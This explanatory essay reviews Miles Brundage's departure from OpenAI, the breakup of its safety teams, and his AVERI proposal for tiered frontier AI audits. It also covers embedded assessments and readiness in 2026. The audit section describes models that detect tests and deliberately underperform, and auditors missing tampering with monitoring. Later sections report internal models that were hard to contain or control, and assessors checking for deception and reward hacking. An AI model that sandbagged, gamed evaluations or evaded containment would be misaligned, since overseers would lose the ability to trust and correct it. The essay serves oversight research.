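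Brundage's definition of readiness included sharing the benefits of AI. He thought it likely that within years, not decades, AI could produce enough growth for people to retire early and live well, provided governments distributed the gains fairly. He worried that before then, people who desperately wanted work would be unable to find it. He wrote that society was not prepared, politically or culturally, for a world where people did not have to work. He also feared a growing divide between those who could pay for the best AI and those who used free versions.

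Brundage's most contested position was that democracies should not race autocracies such as China to build advanced AI. He argued that a race would tempt both sides to neglect safety and could increase the chance of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. He expected Western countries to stay well ahead of China but thought autocracies had enough computing power and technical skill to build very sophisticated systems. He concluded that winning would not remove the danger and that the two sides would have to cooperate. Obsolete contrasts this view with those of Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, all of whom had argued in some form that democracies must prevail.

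He knew that many people would call him naive, and he replied that countries have often cooperated to manage catastrophic risks. He raised a more serious difficulty himself, which is that countries cannot easily prove they are keeping an arms control agreement without revealing sensitive information. He wrote that solving this would take innovation. Until someone solves it, a government that fears cheating has a reason to keep racing. In 2024 he was therefore recommending cooperation before anyone had the tools to police it, though this does not refute his case that racing is dangerous.

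### What became of the AGI Readiness team

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The economic research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under Chatterji. The other members joined various teams, and Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam on moving some projects to the new Mission Alignment team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Meyer that independent research would give Brundage "an impact on a wider scale" and that the company was excited to follow his work. The remarks Meyer quotes do not explain why OpenAI broke up the team.

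Spreading the old team's work around need not do harm, as long as someone still has the time and authority to do each part of it. Specialists who sit with the people building a model may hear about problems sooner than a separate policy group would, and economists may do better under a chief economist.

Rosie Campbell, a member of Brundage's team, joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked with him on testing for dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents and whether AI systems might one day be sentient. She left in late 2024. In her farewell note, she cited Brundage's departure and the end of the team as reasons she thought she could pursue the mission better elsewhere. She was glad that OpenAI had supported such unusual research but could see no place to continue it there. She also wrote that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year. Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some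 of the shifts over the last year* noted that the period coincided with Altman's firing and return, but Campbell did not say which changes she meant.

Musk's lawyers called her as a witness on 7 May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products. She said the company let members of the dissolved teams look for other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She told the court that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did that work.

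According to that account, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that both AGI Readiness and Superalignment would close. But the two teams closed months apart. Fortune (2024) reported the end of Superalignment on 17 May 2024, and Brundage announced the break-up of AGI Readiness on 23 October. The error, whoever made it, does not affect her description of her own choices.

In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer is hard to defend if OpenAI's mission requires it to build AGI itself, but easier if the mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it. Either way, OpenAI could have kept a small policy team even if it needed Microsoft's computers.

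Campbell was not a neutral witness, since Fortune (2025) lists her among 12 former employees who filed a brief in Musk's case in April 2025. But she had made her main complaint months earlier, in her farewell note. She also testified that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes Business Insider's report. Her testimony is good evidence that OpenAI stopped supporting some long-term research, but it does not show that the colleagues who stayed had to abandon theirs.

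Achiam had a reputation for speaking up about safety. In 2018, as a new employee, he told Musk at a staff meeting that Musk's plans for AGI at Tesla sounded reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026) recounts that colleagues, including Amodei, then gave him a trophy urging him never to stop being "a jackass for safety". Even so, by February 2026 OpenAI had also disbanded Mission Alignment, the team that took over some of the projects. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam chief futurist. He left that post in July 2026.

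OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. According to Data Phoenix, a spokesperson said the seven were doing similar work in other roles, but OpenAI did not disclose which roles. The projects Brundage handed over therefore changed hands twice in about 16 months, and outsiders cannot tell which of them continued.

A similar argument arose in August 2026 over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work by subject. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman defended the changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Constantin (2026) objected in *OpenAI preparedness team* that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI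 replied that the team still existed and that the leaders for each subject reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

If that is accurate, one executive can still see all of the Preparedness work. Brundage named no such person for AGI readiness in his post. He said who would take on the economists and some of the projects, but not who would advise the board on whether OpenAI was ready.

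## Brundage's case for outside audits, and readiness in 2026

When Brundage left OpenAI, he wanted AI companies to be able to prove they were being safe without revealing their secrets. In 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank in the United States, to work out how they could do this, and he launched it publicly on 15 January 2026. By then it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

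Brundage told Kahn he had learned at OpenAI that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts, and that "they kind of write their own rules". He expects accounting firms, testing companies and startups to carry out the audits, while AVERI develops standards and encourages companies to adopt them. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he also mentioned plans for a few pilot audits.

### What the auditors would check

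*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proposal in detail. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outsiders verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks would require "deep, secure access to non-public information", which separates an audit from a test that anyone could run on a public chatbot.

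Auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, AI behaving in ways nobody intended, theft of models and data or tampering with them, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. The proposal does not cover wider changes, such as the effect of AI on the economy.

Auditors would also examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer may test its public chatbot thoroughly while its own staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. Engineers may also give a model a new tool or loosen a filter after the audit. Thieves who copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the public version's safeguards.

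### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level indicates how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors trust much of what the company tells them. They check more for themselves as the levels rise, until they can rule out deliberate deception.

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
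| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across several teams | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with hardware |
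| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in cryptography |

After a Level 1 audit, the auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. After a Level 2 audit, they might report that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. A Level 2 audit would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-4o's testing, because auditors could have rerun the disputed persuasion test and interviewed the safety staff.

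Auditors also have to guard against cheating. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) called this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software reduced emissions when it detected a test. At Level 2, auditors would check that the model they examined was the one customers used, and look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

Level 4 is meant to let rival countries prove they are keeping an agreement on AI, a problem Brundage had left open in 2024. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and suggest that the US and China might need it. In January 2026 they considered it not yet feasible. They thought Level 1 was already possible, Level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and Levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term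 goal for the leading companies.

Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a Level 1 audit, $1 million or more for Level 2, and several million dollars a year for the highest levels. OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion from investors when Murati resigned, so a developer of that size could hardly refuse an audit because of its cost.

### The comparison with financial auditing

Shareholders can't inspect a company's private accounts, so they rely on an auditor to do it. The auditor publishes an opinion but keeps the details confidential. Brundage and colleagues want the public to learn about AI safety in a similar way. Financial auditing shows that companies can let outsiders see very sensitive information, and that auditors can check both specific claims and the internal controls behind them.

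Brundage and colleagues also treat financial auditing as a warning. Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. They blame the auditors' dependence on a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. AI audits could easily create the same gap if a company advertised a Level 1 audit as proof that its models were safe.

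The comparison is weakest on standards. Accountants have detailed rules for what belongs in a company's accounts, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no accepted criteria that are detailed enough. Existing laws mostly require companies to have safety policies but specify little of what those policies should contain. If auditors check only whether a company keeps its promises, it can pass by promising little. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore also apply regulations and industry best practice, but much of that still has to be written. AVERI helped draft a first standard for AI evaluations, which Brundage called an early "bronze standard".

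### Why he thinks audits make sense even if AI is a normal technology

Brundage argued in his launch post that audits make sense whether AI could cause a catastrophe or is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. Industries grew up to make electrical products safe and protect credit card details online without anyone having to believe that electricity or the internet would end the world. He wrote that if AI is more dangerous than those technologies, giving it less scrutiny than they receive is "totally insane".

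To support his comparison of AI with other technologies, Brundage asked several AI systems to score the outside scrutiny of each technology over time. He concluded that AI receives far less scrutiny than technologies that could kill fewer people in a single incident, but he warned readers not to take the details too seriously. The history in the paper is better evidence. For example, the US required proof of drug safety only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

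His argument supports some independent checking but does not establish how much is needed. A laboratory can test a vacuum cleaner's battery without reading the manufacturer's internal messages. Someone who considers AI a normal technology could accept Level 1 and reject the years of monitoring at Level 3. Brundage and colleagues allow for this by saying that lower levels may be enough where mistakes would do less harm. They can also reply that a vacuum cleaner stays the same after the test, while a developer can change an AI system overnight.

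### Secrecy and low-grade audits

Auditors who see a company's weights or training methods could leak them, and spies would have more people to target. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies vet auditors, have them work on the company's premises or on computers it issues, and divide the most sensitive information among them. Companies already use similar arrangements when they show their secrets to a possible buyer.

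Newer techniques might let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps both the model and the test questions confidential, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse a Level 2 audit, though it does make Level 4 unlikely to arrive soon.

Bad audits may be harder to prevent. Companies could look for lenient auditors, and auditors who want repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. Brundage worries about firms "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. Few people are qualified to do the work, and Kahn noted that they often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. Brundage proposes to address this with "dream teams" of accountants, security testers, AI safety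 specialists and academics.

He and his co-authors also want an official body to inspect the auditors, fine them and withdraw their credentials. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after Enron. They acknowledge that financial auditing still struggled with conflicts of interest afterward, so an AI version would probably reduce the problem without ending it. They also want progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors.

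### Who would make companies comply

Brundage expects much of the pressure for audits to come from businesses. Large customers could refuse to buy unaudited models, investors could demand audits before they invest, and insurers could do the same before they sell a policy. Kahn pointed out that if OpenAI or Anthropic sold shares to the public, shareholders might sue over a disaster that an audit could have prevented.

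Each kind of pressure has limits. Some insurers have started to exclude harm from AI altogether, and a company without that cover can't get a discount on it for being audited. Customers have no influence over a developer that sells nothing. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, as a developer that does not put sales first. Voluntary audits could even put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they would pay for audits that less careful rivals skipped.

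For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. They acknowledge that this would miss developers that don't sell to governments. They also discuss a general legal requirement, which would cover all developers, but don't recommend a particular design. The proposal is more convincing about what auditors should do than about how to make the least willing companies accept audits.

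### AVERI's own independence

Some of AVERI's donors and collaborators have a stake in its subject. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, is a donor, and two of its staff co-authored the paper. The company writes standards that auditors could apply, so it could gain if audits became common. Other donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but no executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried".

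Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Murati's Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI API credits for using their models. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) summarises an interview in which Brundage said AVERI accepts credits but no cash from frontier developers. The credits still have value, and a company could withdraw them if AVERI criticised it.

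However, Brundage published the list of donors and the offers himself, and wrote that no donor provides most of the money. AVERI also has less opportunity than an auditing firm would to give favourable verdicts in return for money. The conflict of interest would become more serious if AVERI ran a pilot audit of a company whose credits it was using.

### What Brundage said after leaving OpenAI

In March 2025 OpenAI published a post, "How we think about safety and alignment", that attributed its cautious release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Brundage praised most of the post but said no such belief had motivated the release. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and he considered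 this fully consistent with the company's current approach.

Brundage was more worried about the future. He thought the post implied that OpenAI should "just keep shipping" unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". He had taken part in the GPT-2 discussions, so he had first-hand knowledge but also his own decisions to defend. He criticised OpenAI's reasoning but did not accuse it of releasing a particular unsafe model.

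Brundage's statements in January 2026 were closer to a judgement on readiness. He and his co-authors wrote that outsiders had no reliable way to verify AI companies' claims about safety and security. In his launch post he also saw progress, since AI now received some outside scrutiny, compared with almost none a decade earlier. He thought effective auditing was difficult but achievable.

### The outside assessors of autumn 2026

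Later that year, AI companies began to give outsiders internal access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, describes arrangements in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Two GovAI researchers worked on both this paper and Brundage's, so its support for outside scrutiny is not entirely independent of his.

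On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them.

Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for assessors, one of which is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to be able to fix problems first, so this principle is reasonable if the delays are short.

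OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project at OpenAI's offices. Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended.

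In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that it did not meet Altman's pledge, but he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. Six weeks is a typical length for a Level 1 audit. Transluce works on site, which gives it better access than many outside testers have had, but its review of one set of tests is much narrower than the company-wide assessment Brundage wants.

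### How his 2024 judgement stands

Brundage's definition of readiness covered developing, deploying and governing AI. The verdicts below apply that definition to events of late 2026 and are not his.

The evidence on development is worrying. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. A developer that struggles to control a model it has already built is not yet ready to develop that model safely. Finding faults in testing does not by itself show that a company is unready, because a well-prepared company would find them too.

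Axios reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released. If they are right, the companies aren't ready to deploy those models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Such restraint would be the opposite of the "just keep shipping" attitude that Brundage criticised in 2025. But it would not fully solve the problem, because keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, as Anthropic said.

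Governance has improved, but the new scrutiny still depends heavily on the companies' consent. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its pilot as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's broader pledge. Outsiders can criticise a company for narrowing a promise in this way, but they can't force it to allow more scrutiny. Some people in the industry want more help from government. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees had asked the US to help them pace AI progress.

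In 2024 Brundage left open whether companies and governments would be ready by the time it mattered. Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" in September 2026 suggests that OpenAI's leaders no longer thought that time was distant. Whether or not "AGI" is the right label, companies need to be ready for the systems they have already built, and Axios reported that many of their employees thought the companies were not ready.
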